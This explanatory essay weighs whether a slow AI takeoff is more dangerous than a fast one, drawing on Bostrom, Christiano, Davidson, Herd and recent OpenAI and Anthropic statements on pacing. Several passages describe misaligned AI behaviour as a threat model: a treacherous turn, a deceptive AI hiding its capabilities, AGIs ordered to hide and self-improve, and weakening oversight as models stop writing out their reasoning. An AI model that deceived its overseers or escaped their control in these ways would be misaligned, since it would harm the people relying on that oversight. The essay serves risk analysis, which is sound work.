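# Is a slow AI takeoff more dangerous than a fast one?

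## What slow and fast takeoff mean, and what is being compared

An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. In a slow takeoff, the transition lasts years or decades, and people widely use the intermediate systems. In a fast takeoff, it lasts days to months, and the intermediate systems give little warning. Most writers on AI risk think a slow takeoff is safer. A smaller group argues that it has dangers of its own, though few of them call it worse overall.

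Much of the danger in either case comes from failing to align AI systems, that is, to make them pursue what their developers or users intend. Misalignment in a weak system is usually a nuisance. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* gives the example of users who bypass a language model's safeguards, after which the developer fixes the flaw in the next version. Developers can't count on making such a fix if the system is capable enough to stop people from changing it.

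Takeoff speed is different from timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be from now until AI reaches a given level. Takeoff begins only once AI is roughly at the human level, so a person can expect a short timeline and a slow takeoff. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster writing in Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) very soon, and then expect it to change the physical world very slowly.

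### Three definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's classic definition, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is based on how long it would take, once a machine reached the general human level, for some machine to become radically superintelligent. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) quotes Bostrom's endpoint as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal".

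Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, in a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project, used a lower endpoint and shorter timescales than Bostrom. They measured from the first near-human-level AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas (or to a world where AI does almost all the economically productive work). They called a takeoff fast if it happens over months, weeks or days, and slow if it happens over years or decades. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale but slow on theirs. Later usage has moved further toward shorter timescales. CeSIA's chapter, for example, calls a takeoff slow if it takes "months or years".

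Both definitions require someone to judge when AI has reached human level, which is awkward because AI systems may surpass people at some tasks long before others. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on economic output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval starts. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because in a growing economy output also at least doubles over any four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling.

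Output that grows at a rate *g* per year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3% a year, close to the world's present rate, doubling takes about 23 years. At 19% it takes four years, and at 100% it takes one. Suppose growth runs at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in successive years and output then doubles in the fifth. Output has already multiplied by 2.4 before the fifth year, so this is a slow takeoff. If growth instead runs at 3%, 4%, 6% and 10% in the first four years, output has risen by only a quarter before it doubles in the fifth, so the takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff involves several years of growth at around six times the present rate. Barnett calls a third possibility, in which output never doubles in a single year, "no takeoff".

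Christiano thinks the two camps disagree mostly about what the world will look like before powerful AI arrives. He expects weaker AI systems to have already transformed it by then. He describes people who expect a fast takeoff as picturing a world much like that of 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

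Economic output may be a poor measure of takeoff speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast view, that regulators can keep useful but imperfect AI, such as self-driving cars, off the market for years, and that a deceptive AI might hide how capable it is. Growth figures would then stay flat until very late, even if AI's abilities had been climbing steadily. For this sort of reason, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", which concerns how quickly AI improves, from "impact takeoff", which concerns how quickly its effects on the world grow. Cotra prefers a physical measure of how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each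 calendar year after AI automates their intellectual work.

### Four things people mean by "slow"

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, which is the plainest sense of "slow", but the word is often used to mean smooth. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one roughly in line with what people would have expected from extrapolating past progress. To measure a departure from that trend, he borrows Katja Grace's method of counting how many years of earlier progress it would have taken to get the same improvement. A jump worth ten years of progress is a large surprise however long the rest of the takeoff lasts. CeSIA allows for both mixed cases, a long takeoff with sudden breakthroughs and a very quick one along a predictable curve.

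A world is multipolar when several actors hold comparably powerful AI, and unipolar when one is far ahead. Long takeoffs and multipolar worlds tend to go together, because time lets rivals catch up, but neither guarantees the other. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, argued the gradual side against Yudkowsky in 2008, and people still call his view "slow". But on Barnett's account, he expected that no single project would outstrip the rest of the world. He also thought that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months.

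Finally, people hear "slow takeoff" and think powerful AI is a long way off. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that policymakers will misread the phrase this way. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", and weakly expects smooth takeoff to take less calendar time on average, because useful early systems help to build their successors. Christiano likewise wrote that slow takeoff seems to mean a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky quotes that line and objects to it.

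In Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Davidson describes a takeoff that is smooth but still quick. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run a great many copies on the same chips. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Davidson starts from an outside estimate that training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations and assumes that it lasted four months, which implies chips capable of about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Producing one token, a fragment of a word, takes about 10¹² operations. Those chips could therefore produce three million tokens per second, enough to work on 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens per second each.

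He then assumes that each new generation has ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training then takes a hundred times as much compute, and running the model takes ten times as much, so the number of tasks the company can run in parallel grows tenfold per generation, reaching tens of millions two generations after GPT-4. If a model of that generation did AI research as well as the average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would in effect grow from hundreds to tens of millions. Davidson's best guess is that AI that could easily overthrow humanity would follow in less than a year. In this scenario, progress moves much faster along the existing capability curve, without a jump.

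The argument is weakest in assuming that tens of millions of artificial researchers could all find useful work. They might spend most of their time waiting for long training runs to finish or for factories to make more chips, in which case research would speed up only a little. Davidson's fuller model includes such bottlenecks and still gives a short central estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expects about three years from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them, and then one to twelve months to superintelligence. Whether this counts as slow depends on the starting point. The takeoff would last years if measured from the 20% mark, with weaker systems at work throughout, but no more than a year if measured from human-level AI, as Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure it.

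Measurements available in October 2026 fit some of these senses of "slow" but not others. An MIT study of thousands of real-world tasks from the US economy found abilities rising rapidly but smoothly, according to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026). MIT FutureTech's notice of the same study (2026) acknowledges that the research organization METR has found something more like surges, with models going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. METR also tracks the length of task that models can complete half the time, and in 2025 it reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months. Large gaps remained in April 2026, when MIT FutureTech cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Progress so far looks fairly smooth, and several companies share the frontier, which fits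 two of the senses, but nothing about this progress suggests a late start. These figures are little help in judging how long a takeoff would last. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, and a smooth rise up to now could be the opening of Davidson's quick scenario or the early part of a much longer one.

### What "more dangerous" could mean

Someone who calls slow takeoff more dangerous may mean that it is worse in one respect or that it carries more total risk. Showing that it is worse in one respect does not establish that total risk is higher, because a slow takeoff might bring in more rivals and still be safer overall.

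Slow takeoff may also be more dangerous for some safety plans but not for others. In a fast takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, whoever has the first powerful system controls the whole process, so a plan that relies on one careful team solving alignment in advance has some chance of working. In a slow takeoff there are many chances to affect events but "no real locus of control", since the outcome depends on competition among governments and companies. That makes the careful team's plan less likely to work, but the extra time may help people who plan to test weaker systems and persuade governments to act on the results.

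The comparison also depends on what is held fixed. If human-level AI arrives in the same year either way, a slow takeoff adds time after that date. If slow takeoffs tend to start earlier, some of the added time replaces years people would otherwise have had to prepare. People disagree about whether slow takeoffs do start earlier. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out an argument that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, while Cotra thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer wait for full automation of science.

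Whether a slow takeoff would be more dangerous than a fast one is a separate question from which is more likely, and far more of the literature is about likelihood. Bostrom modeled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely because he expected the effort to rise steeply once AI could contribute to it, and the difficulty probably to fall. Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, though he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. He argues that a cruder version of a technology is easier to build, and that a cruder AGI would have almost as big an impact.

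Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out this gap in 2014, and their advice shows why it matters. They preferred slow takeoff, mainly because they expected it to allow much more safety work, and said people should generally push for it where they can. Yet they advised safety researchers to concentrate on fast takeoff, where less work would be done in total and each extra piece would matter more.

People may be able to shift the odds of a slow or fast takeoff somewhat, but they can't simply choose a speed, since competition and the technology itself may set the pace. Davidson writes in Planned Obsolescence that companies could decline to use AI to accelerate AI research. He expects the temptation to be strong, and thinks companies are more likely to hold back if they have made specific, verifiable commitments in advance. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the choice of design could also affect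 the speed. An AI modeled on the brain would be harder to understand and control, but for the same reason it might be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They thought this might be reason enough to prefer such designs. Even someone with no influence over the speed would need to know which dangers come with each, because preparing for a takeoff of ten years differs from preparing for one of ten weeks.

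## The case that slower is safer

The case for a slow takeoff is mostly about what people could do with the added time. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord set it out in 2014, nobody knew what form advanced AI would take. Safety research was therefore nearsighted, in their word, and a researcher could spend years on a problem that the eventual systems didn't have. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have time to work with a much better understanding of the threat and could choose their projects accordingly, which could make their work several times more valuable.

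Their second reason, which they thought might be more important, was that concern would spread. Once the danger seemed imminent, public support for safety work might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and people might do hundreds of times as much of it as before. Some research has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the last, and adding researchers can't speed that up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the quantity of good work to outweigh this, and a slower takeoff also leaves more time for sequential work.

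The two gains multiply, so if each year of work became three times as useful and people did two hundred times as much of it, the total amount of useful work would be six hundred times larger. The figures are only illustrative, but gains this large help explain why they thought the volume of safety work could outweigh everything else they knew about which takeoff was preferable.

The third reason is that a slow takeoff would probably be multipolar, since rivals could catch up and a commercial developer would be likely to license copies of its system for many uses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure that a multipolar world is better overall, but they saw advantages in it. In the short term it would probably keep something close to the existing balance of power, which leaves more time for safety work. It would also depend less on any single system, which they valued partly because of the risk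 of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. OpenAI made a similar point in June 2026, when it called a future with broadly distributed power the safer one because more of the world could then help build resilience.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised pushing for a slow takeoff but aiming early safety research at a fast one. The second part of this advice follows from diminishing returns. If the chance of a good outcome rises with the logarithm of the total amount of safety work, the benefit of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to that total. If a slow takeoff would attract two hundred times as much work as a fast one, an extra year would do two hundred times as much good in the fast case. Even someone who gives a fast takeoff only a 10% chance should then expect about 22 times as much benefit from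 work aimed at it as from work aimed at a slow one (0.1 × 200 against 0.9 × 1).

That reasoning takes the odds of a fast takeoff as given, but broader strategic decisions may change those odds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it was a mistake to plan as if a fast takeoff were certain. They worried, for example, about how much attention safety researchers were giving to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses the gains to improve it further. Publicizing how powerful this could be might encourage someone to build it.

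### Altman's preferred combination

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination (quoted in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*). Some people prefer the opposite, long timelines with a fast takeoff. Altman thought short timelines would make coordination easier. He also thought they would make a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning computing power that is available but not yet used for AI. A slow takeoff would in turn give people time to find out by experiment how to solve the safety problem, and to adapt.

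Altman's passage comes from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which OpenAI also explained how it meant to use the time. It would release increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, to avoid having only one chance to get things right. It argued that a gradual transition would let people see the benefits and harms for themselves, and let governments make rules while the stakes were still fairly low. The company reported that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly, and thought developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical points.

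*Short timelines*, a post also from 2023, tries to reconstruct Altman's reasoning well enough that he would recognize it as his own. Neither of its two writers worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the argument. The post divides it into four claims: a slow, continuous takeoff is safer; it is more likely if AGI comes soon; time during takeoff is worth more than time before it; and people can get through such a takeoff safely.

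Their argument for the first claim is that safety work and regulation have to keep pace with what AI can do. A sudden jump could take AI beyond existing safeguards, and a fast takeoff leaves no time to build new ones or to coordinate once the danger is clear. Smooth progress also allows bootstrapping, in which developers use each generation of AI to help align the next, for example GPT-5 to align GPT-6. The older model has a fair chance of being useful if the newer one is only a little more capable, but it may not help at all after a large jump. The post therefore favors smooth progress even if the takeoff turns out to be relatively fast.

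Bootstrapping needs an assistant that is good enough to help and too weak to be dangerous. People who think this is possible argue that it is much easier to build an AI that helps with alignment research than to solve alignment directly, and much easier to judge such research than to do it. They also think fairly narrow systems will be enough. Language models already give some help without threatening humanity, so on this view they should be able to help build a system that is slightly better at alignment and still no threat, which could then help build the next one. Since the assistants are always older models, building them does little to advance the frontier.

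The second claim is that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early. The post accepts that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be better still, because people would get the same time during takeoff and more time before it, but argues that this combination is harder to get. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most openly accepted that AI is risky. Advanced AI also took so much computing power that it was obvious who was building it. If AGI came later, there might be more developers, spread over more countries, and some might be less cautious. Slow takeoffs also leave more actors with powerful models, a drawback that an early start would partly offset.

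### Compute overhang

Suppose governments ban any training run larger than today's for six years, and the price of computing halves every two years. When the ban ends, a developer can spend the same money as before and use eight times as much compute, in one step. If investors are by then willing to put in five times as much money, the developer can use forty times as much compute. Without the ban, developers would first have trained models with two and four times today's compute, and people would have seen how those behaved before anyone trained a larger one.

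Besides a ban, *Short timelines* lists advances in computing technology and sudden increases in the capital available for it as ways an overhang could build up or appear. It also says the overhang in 2023 was plausibly low compared with what it would be later, which is the other half of the argument that an early AGI would have a slower takeoff.

If overhangs of unused compute are dangerous, slowing AI development while they grow could be more dangerous than letting it continue. For the leading developer in a race, the safer choice might be to use up the overhang now and accept that AGI will come sooner. The same reasoning applies to releasing models. If one company holds a system back, another may release something similar later, either because information leaks or because it develops the capability independently. The public then sees a bigger jump than it otherwise would have, and regulators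 and safety researchers lose the chance to learn from an earlier release.

### A month now for a month later

The argument also depends on a third claim, that time during takeoff is worth giving up earlier time for. *Short timelines* describes three uses for that time. Safety researchers could run experiments on very powerful systems, so they might do most of their useful work in this period. Governments tend to regulate in response to events and need time to draft, approve and apply their measures, so the months after very powerful systems come into use but before AGI matter most. The public would also be learning how to use AI well and fight its bad effects.

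If moving faster removes *a* months before takeoff and adds *b* months during it, the trade is worthwhile when a month during takeoff is worth more than *a*/*b* months before. Giving up twelve months to gain six breaks even if a month during takeoff is worth two before. By that standard, the trade looks good if Cotton-Barratt and Ord were right that safety work becomes several times more valuable once researchers know what they are dealing with, even before counting the extra people who would join in. But they were arguing about how long takeoff should last and did not address when it should begin.

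The post's writers say they understand the fourth claim least well, because it depends on how hard alignment is. Part of the argument is that leading developers could coordinate and slow down once a test revealed dangerous abilities, which would give them enough time to solve alignment or agree on a longer slowdown. Another part is that language models may be unusually easy to align. The writers quote Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI. Leike wrote that a few years earlier, the likely route to AGI had seemed to be agents trained from scratch in games, which would have known little about human values. Language models, he wrote, start out knowing a lot about what people want and don't pursue goals of their own by default.

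### Statements from 2025 and 2026

*How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, is OpenAI's clearest account of why smooth progress matters. OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI arriving in a single discontinuous moment, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI came all at once, people could practice for it only by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to deserve, as OpenAI says it did when it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing systems helps safety.

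In early 2025 Altman also told Reddit users that he found a fast takeoff more plausible than he had a couple of years before, according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*. He could still prefer a slow takeoff, since this comment was only about how plausible a fast one is.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a good example of the learning this view relies on. While trying out a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It found, among other things, that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. The company also built new tests from the failures, and a monitor that reviews the whole course of a model's actions instead of one action at a time. OpenAI reported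 that improving on the new tests led to safer behavior in actual use, and it restored limited access. This is one company's account of its own product, but it fits the theory's prediction that limited failures will be diagnosed and fixed before wide release.

By mid-2026 the leading companies were also asking for ways to slow down deliberately. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary so that safety, alignment and society's resilience could keep up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. At about the same time, researchers at Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier work, according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI's "third phase" and IPO-day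 priorities*. Altman repeated in a July podcast that the pace might have to come down so that society could prepare. Inc. Russia contrasted this with 2023, when he criticized an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

OpenAI now also wants safety checks to begin before a model is finished. In September 2026 Altman said that older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and that attention now had to move to how companies develop them. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying that "pacing" doesn't mean stopping but does mean accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

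At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say where it should be or who would enforce it.

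On the same day, 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit for recursive self-improvement that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. Anthropic will start with 14 days and has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei thinks halting AI development is neither practical nor desirable. He wants the waiting period partly to give human researchers time to study each new model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If each generation must help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the AI works, and a 14-day wait allows at most about 26.

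OpenAI still prefers a gradual takeoff, but it has changed how it hopes to get one. Altman's 2023 argument relied heavily on starting early, with coordinated slowdowns kept for critical moments later on. In 2026 he was asking for deliberate pacing straight away. The idea wasn't entirely new to him, since the *Short timelines* post quotes a 2023 proposal by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever for an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities.

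### What the case assumes

Extra time makes people safer only if they can learn from it and act on what they learn. That takes at least four assumptions.

1. Failures are visible early, while systems are still too weak to do irreparable damage. An AI heading for a treacherous turn would give people false comfort. Developers also have to be able to see what their systems are doing, and this may get harder. One current method is to read the reasoning that models write out as they work. Brockman has warned that it may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

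2. Lessons carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones. The whole bootstrapping argument depends on this. OpenAI itself describes insights from earlier models and other training methods as useful but not definitive for future ones.

3. Institutions respond, and soon enough. Concern has to turn into research, funding and rules, and only the record of past failures can show how often it does. Smooth progress doesn't guarantee that there will be time for this. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of an AGI safety report, describes a future without large jumps in ability for a given growth in compute and research effort, in which acceleration could still leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react. The report's answer is to use AI to speed up the safety work as well.

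4. Developers can act on what they learn. They have to know how to fix the fault, and they have to be willing to delay while they fix it, even if competitors carry on. OpenAI says its pause in training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost", and Constantin reports that it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

Altman's 2023 version also assumes that an early start would make the takeoff slower. *Short timelines* lists several related questions on which people could reasonably disagree, including whether the compute overhang will grow or shrink over time, whether anyone can slow AI development without adding to the overhang, and whether today's developers are more cautious than later ones would be. Someone who rejects Altman's view on all of these can still accept the 2014 argument for a slow takeoff.

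## The argument from many rivals: powerful AI spreads before anyone can secure it

Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw advantages in a multipolar world, but other writers see it as one of the main dangers of a slow takeoff. A reader made this argument in a 2018 comment on Christiano's case for expecting a slow takeoff, calling a slow takeoff worse than a fast one "at least in some ways".

The commenter assumed that making an AI safe probably makes it somewhat less capable. After a fast takeoff, the first aligned AI has no equals. Its strongest opponents are people, and it only has to be capable enough to stop anyone who tries to build a misaligned system. After a sufficiently slow takeoff, several superintelligent systems are already in use, and at least some of them are probably misaligned. The aligned ones have to compete with those systems while staying safe. An aligned AI therefore needs to be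 more capable after a slow takeoff, so any capability given up for safety is a bigger problem.

Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra time, money, testing or computing power it takes to build an AI that does a task safely. In a 2021 discussion, *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, Steve Byrnes explained why a low tax helps at either speed. In a fast takeoff, some developers will accept the tax and others won't, and a low tax makes it more likely that a careful developer finishes first. In a slow takeoff, safety depends on the choices of many developers. They might all accept 1% more training time, but Byrnes thought it much less promising to ask them for a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing. If the 2018 commenter is right, the tax also matters after release, because the safe system has to compete with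 unsafe ones. With a tax close to zero, it competes on nearly equal terms, which makes the argument much weaker.

The comment is about what an aligned AI must do once someone has built it, but most of the case for a slow takeoff is about how likely anyone is to build one. If the first system in a fast takeoff is misaligned, people may not get a chance to build a second. So someone could accept everything in the comment and still prefer a slow takeoff.

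A reply in the same thread agreed that neither scenario is strictly easier, since each rules out some plans that would work in the other. Because the real world will be messier than either scenario, the reply recommended looking for plans that work across several simple scenarios. Plans that each suit only one scenario may all fail if the real world matches none of those scenarios.

### How AI spreads when takeoff takes years

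The leading developer's system has little time to reach anyone else in a takeoff of a few weeks, but it could spread widely in a takeoff of several years. The developer may license it to customers. Competitors can imitate it by reading published research, hiring people who worked on it, or training their own models on its answers. Just knowing that something is possible also helps them decide where to spend their money.

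Powerful AI can also spread through theft. A trained model is a set of numbers in computer files, so a thief who copies the files gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for it. Some developers publish these files, and anyone with the right hardware can then run the open-weight model or alter it, including by training away its safeguards. The developer can't recall files that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas it could cut off a customer who misused a licensed system.

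The cost of matching a system also falls over time. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to train, and the price of matching it drops by a factor of three each year as chips and methods improve. After three months a rival would still need about $760 million. After four years it would need about $12 million, which many companies and nearly every government could afford.

These figures are made up, and calendar time isn't a perfect guide, because AI might discover years' worth of cheaper training methods in weeks during a fast takeoff. But the developer whose AI made the discoveries would have them first, and rivals would still need time to copy them, raise money and get chips.

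Some of these routes add more danger than others. Licensed copies of an aligned system are still aligned, at least at first. An imitator has to solve alignment again for its own system, and someone who alters an open-weight model may not want it to be aligned. So a million copies of one aligned system could be safer than ten systems from ten developers.

### One developer or ten

Suppose each of *n* developers independently has the same chance, *p*, of releasing a catastrophically misaligned system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, the risk is about 40% with ten developers and slightly more than 50% with fourteen. To keep the total risk at 5%, each of ten developers would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.5%.

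More years can raise the risk as much as more developers. If each developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophic release in any given year, ten developers over five years also have about a 40% chance of at least one such release.

Ten developers in a slow takeoff could still be safer than one in a fast takeoff, because *p* may differ between the two. Suppose the lone developer, working in a hurry with no earlier failures to learn from, has a 20% chance of disaster. Ten developers are then safer in total if each keeps its risk below about 2.2%, roughly a ninth of the lone developer's. The extra time and safety work of a slow takeoff might achieve that, but it is a demanding standard, and the least careful developer may fall well short of it.

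The assumption that developers fail independently is also doubtful. They may use similar designs, train on similar data and copy one another's safety methods. If ten developers all rely on one method, and the only risk is a 5% chance that the method is flawed, the total risk is 5%. Suppose instead that there is a 4% chance that a shared flaw makes every system fail, and that independent risks bring each developer's total to 5%. The chance of at least one failure is then about 14%.

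The total doesn't reflect one drawback of similarity, which is that a shared flaw would produce ten misaligned systems at once and leave no aligned one to oppose them. If independent developers fail one at a time, the other nine may have aligned systems that can help contain the damage. It is hard to predict how similar the systems will be. As long as nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, developers have reason to try different methods, but once one seems to work, they have good reason to copy it closely.

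Finally, the calculation counts every bad release as a catastrophe. If defenses stop 80% of them, each developer's risk falls from 5% to 1%, and the total for ten developers falls from 40% to just under 10%. Defenses would have to stop about 90% to bring the total down to 5%, the risk from a single developer without them. The share stopped may rise during a takeoff as defenders learn from the failures they contain, or fall if AI gets better at attacking than at defending.

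### Obedient AI in many hands

Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that a fairly slow takeoff could end in disaster even if developers solve alignment. He expects the first aligned AGIs to follow orders, because people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's, and because it is probably easier to make an AI obedient than to give it good values.

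The first people to control a powerful AI might try to stop anyone else from getting one. Writers on AI risk call this a "pivotal act". A vastly superhuman system might manage it by sending out microscopic machines to melt the world's AI chips. Herd thinks the first AGI of a slow takeoff would have to use more ordinary methods, such as hacking rival projects to sabotage them and then monitoring the whole world for new ones. The people in charge might not dare to try, and an attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war. A government would be more likely to try, but its attempt would also be more likely to escalate into nuclear war.

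If nobody succeeds, more and more people come to control AGIs that can improve themselves. Sooner or later one of these people tells an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, and use them to make itself more intelligent and develop new weapons. The factories could be underground or far from Earth. Herd thinks whoever starts first probably wins, so the outcome may be extinction or a permanent dystopia run by the most ruthless owner.

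Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played once by a growing number of players. Each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, and nobody can punish betrayal later because there is no second round. The comparison is a little too pessimistic for actors who would rather live in peace than rule the world. They would attack only if they feared that someone else was about to, and trustworthy inspections could reassure them. But some people do want to rule the world, and the more people have an AGI, the more likely it is that one of them does. If each owner has a 2% chance of wanting to rule the world, the chance that at least one does is about 18% among ten owners and 87% among a hundred.

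Whether that one person could succeed depends on the technology. Herd quotes Eli Tyre, who reached similar conclusions, on when a pivotal act would be necessary. The decisive form of conflict would have to favor attackers or the more intelligent side, and someone would have to be able to develop and use it cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds these conditions plausible because of adverse selection. An attacker can search many possible methods and needs only one that meets the conditions, while defenders have to guard against every method that does.

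One commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's argument. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because a winning attack has to stop others from building AI that could displace the winner. Herd replied that a pivotal act can be feasible but still bloody and dangerous, so decent people would put it off, and someone with fewer scruples might act first. This resolves the contradiction, but it makes the danger depend less on the technology and more on who holds it and how long they hesitate.

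Herd offered several ways out. A few owners with similar values could act together to prevent further spread. Deterrence and non-proliferation agreements might work for AGI as they have so far for nuclear weapons, though only nine countries have those. A coalition of loosely cooperating AGIs could watch everyone, perhaps with encryption that protects privacy, if such a system is possible. Two days after publishing, he added that the danger now seemed so obvious that he thought the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spread, even at some risk. He also thought people could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments. He hopes for a moratorium on further AGI development, enforced with as little force as possible, whose sponsors share the benefits of their AI to win over other governments.

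Herd argues that a slow takeoff makes it harder to prevent the spread of AGI, and that this spread is dangerous even if technical alignment works. He doesn't judge whether a slow or fast takeoff is more dangerous overall.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019, Bostrom proposed a more general form of this worry, the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and gray ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological progress continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first changes how it governs itself.

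Bostrom calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, or solve global problems that require states to cooperate. And people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would use a destructive technology if they could.

Bostrom's best-known example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs scarce material and a large industrial effort, but scientists couldn't have been sure of that before they studied the physics. If anyone could have released nuclear energy by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass, a few people would have destroyed cities, and no ordinary police force could have prevented it. This resembles what Herd fears in the later stages of his scenario. Bostrom also describes a different danger,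 in which a few powerful states have weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first. That is close to the early stages of Herd's scenario, when only a few governments have AGI.

The hypothesis isn't about takeoff speed and doesn't settle which speed is better. If a certain level of AI is a black ball in many hands, a slow takeoff is dangerous because it lets that level spread. But it also gives governments more time to build the policing and international institutions that Bostrom thinks would be needed. The danger of a slow takeoff therefore depends on whether the technology spreads faster than governments can agree on controls. A fast takeoff might prevent the spread, but only by putting one developer in control before any such institutions exist.

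### One developer could still win

A slow takeoff might not leave many rivals in the end. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* ("soft" here means slow), Kokotajlo (2019) argued this by analogy to historical examples. He offered it as, at best, one argument among many.

A lead of fixed length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. Suppose one country is a year ahead of another on the same path of economic growth. If output grows 3% a year, the leader's output is only 3% larger. If output doubles every year, the leader's is twice as large, and if it doubles every three months, sixteen times as large. Christiano's definition of slow takeoff allows growth to become this fast, provided output has first doubled over a four-year period. A lead too small to matter at the start could therefore be decisive near the end, even if the follower is still only a year behind.

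Higher output doesn't necessarily give the leader more power, and followers have advantages too. Copying is usually quicker than inventing, and stealing a model may take days, no matter how long the leader spent developing it. The leader would also have to keep its discoveries secret while using them heavily enough to benefit. The size of today's gaps between developers depends partly on how they are measured. Even an accurate gap in months isn't enough by itself to tell whether followers will catch up, because the advantage it gives the leader depends on how fast AI is improving.

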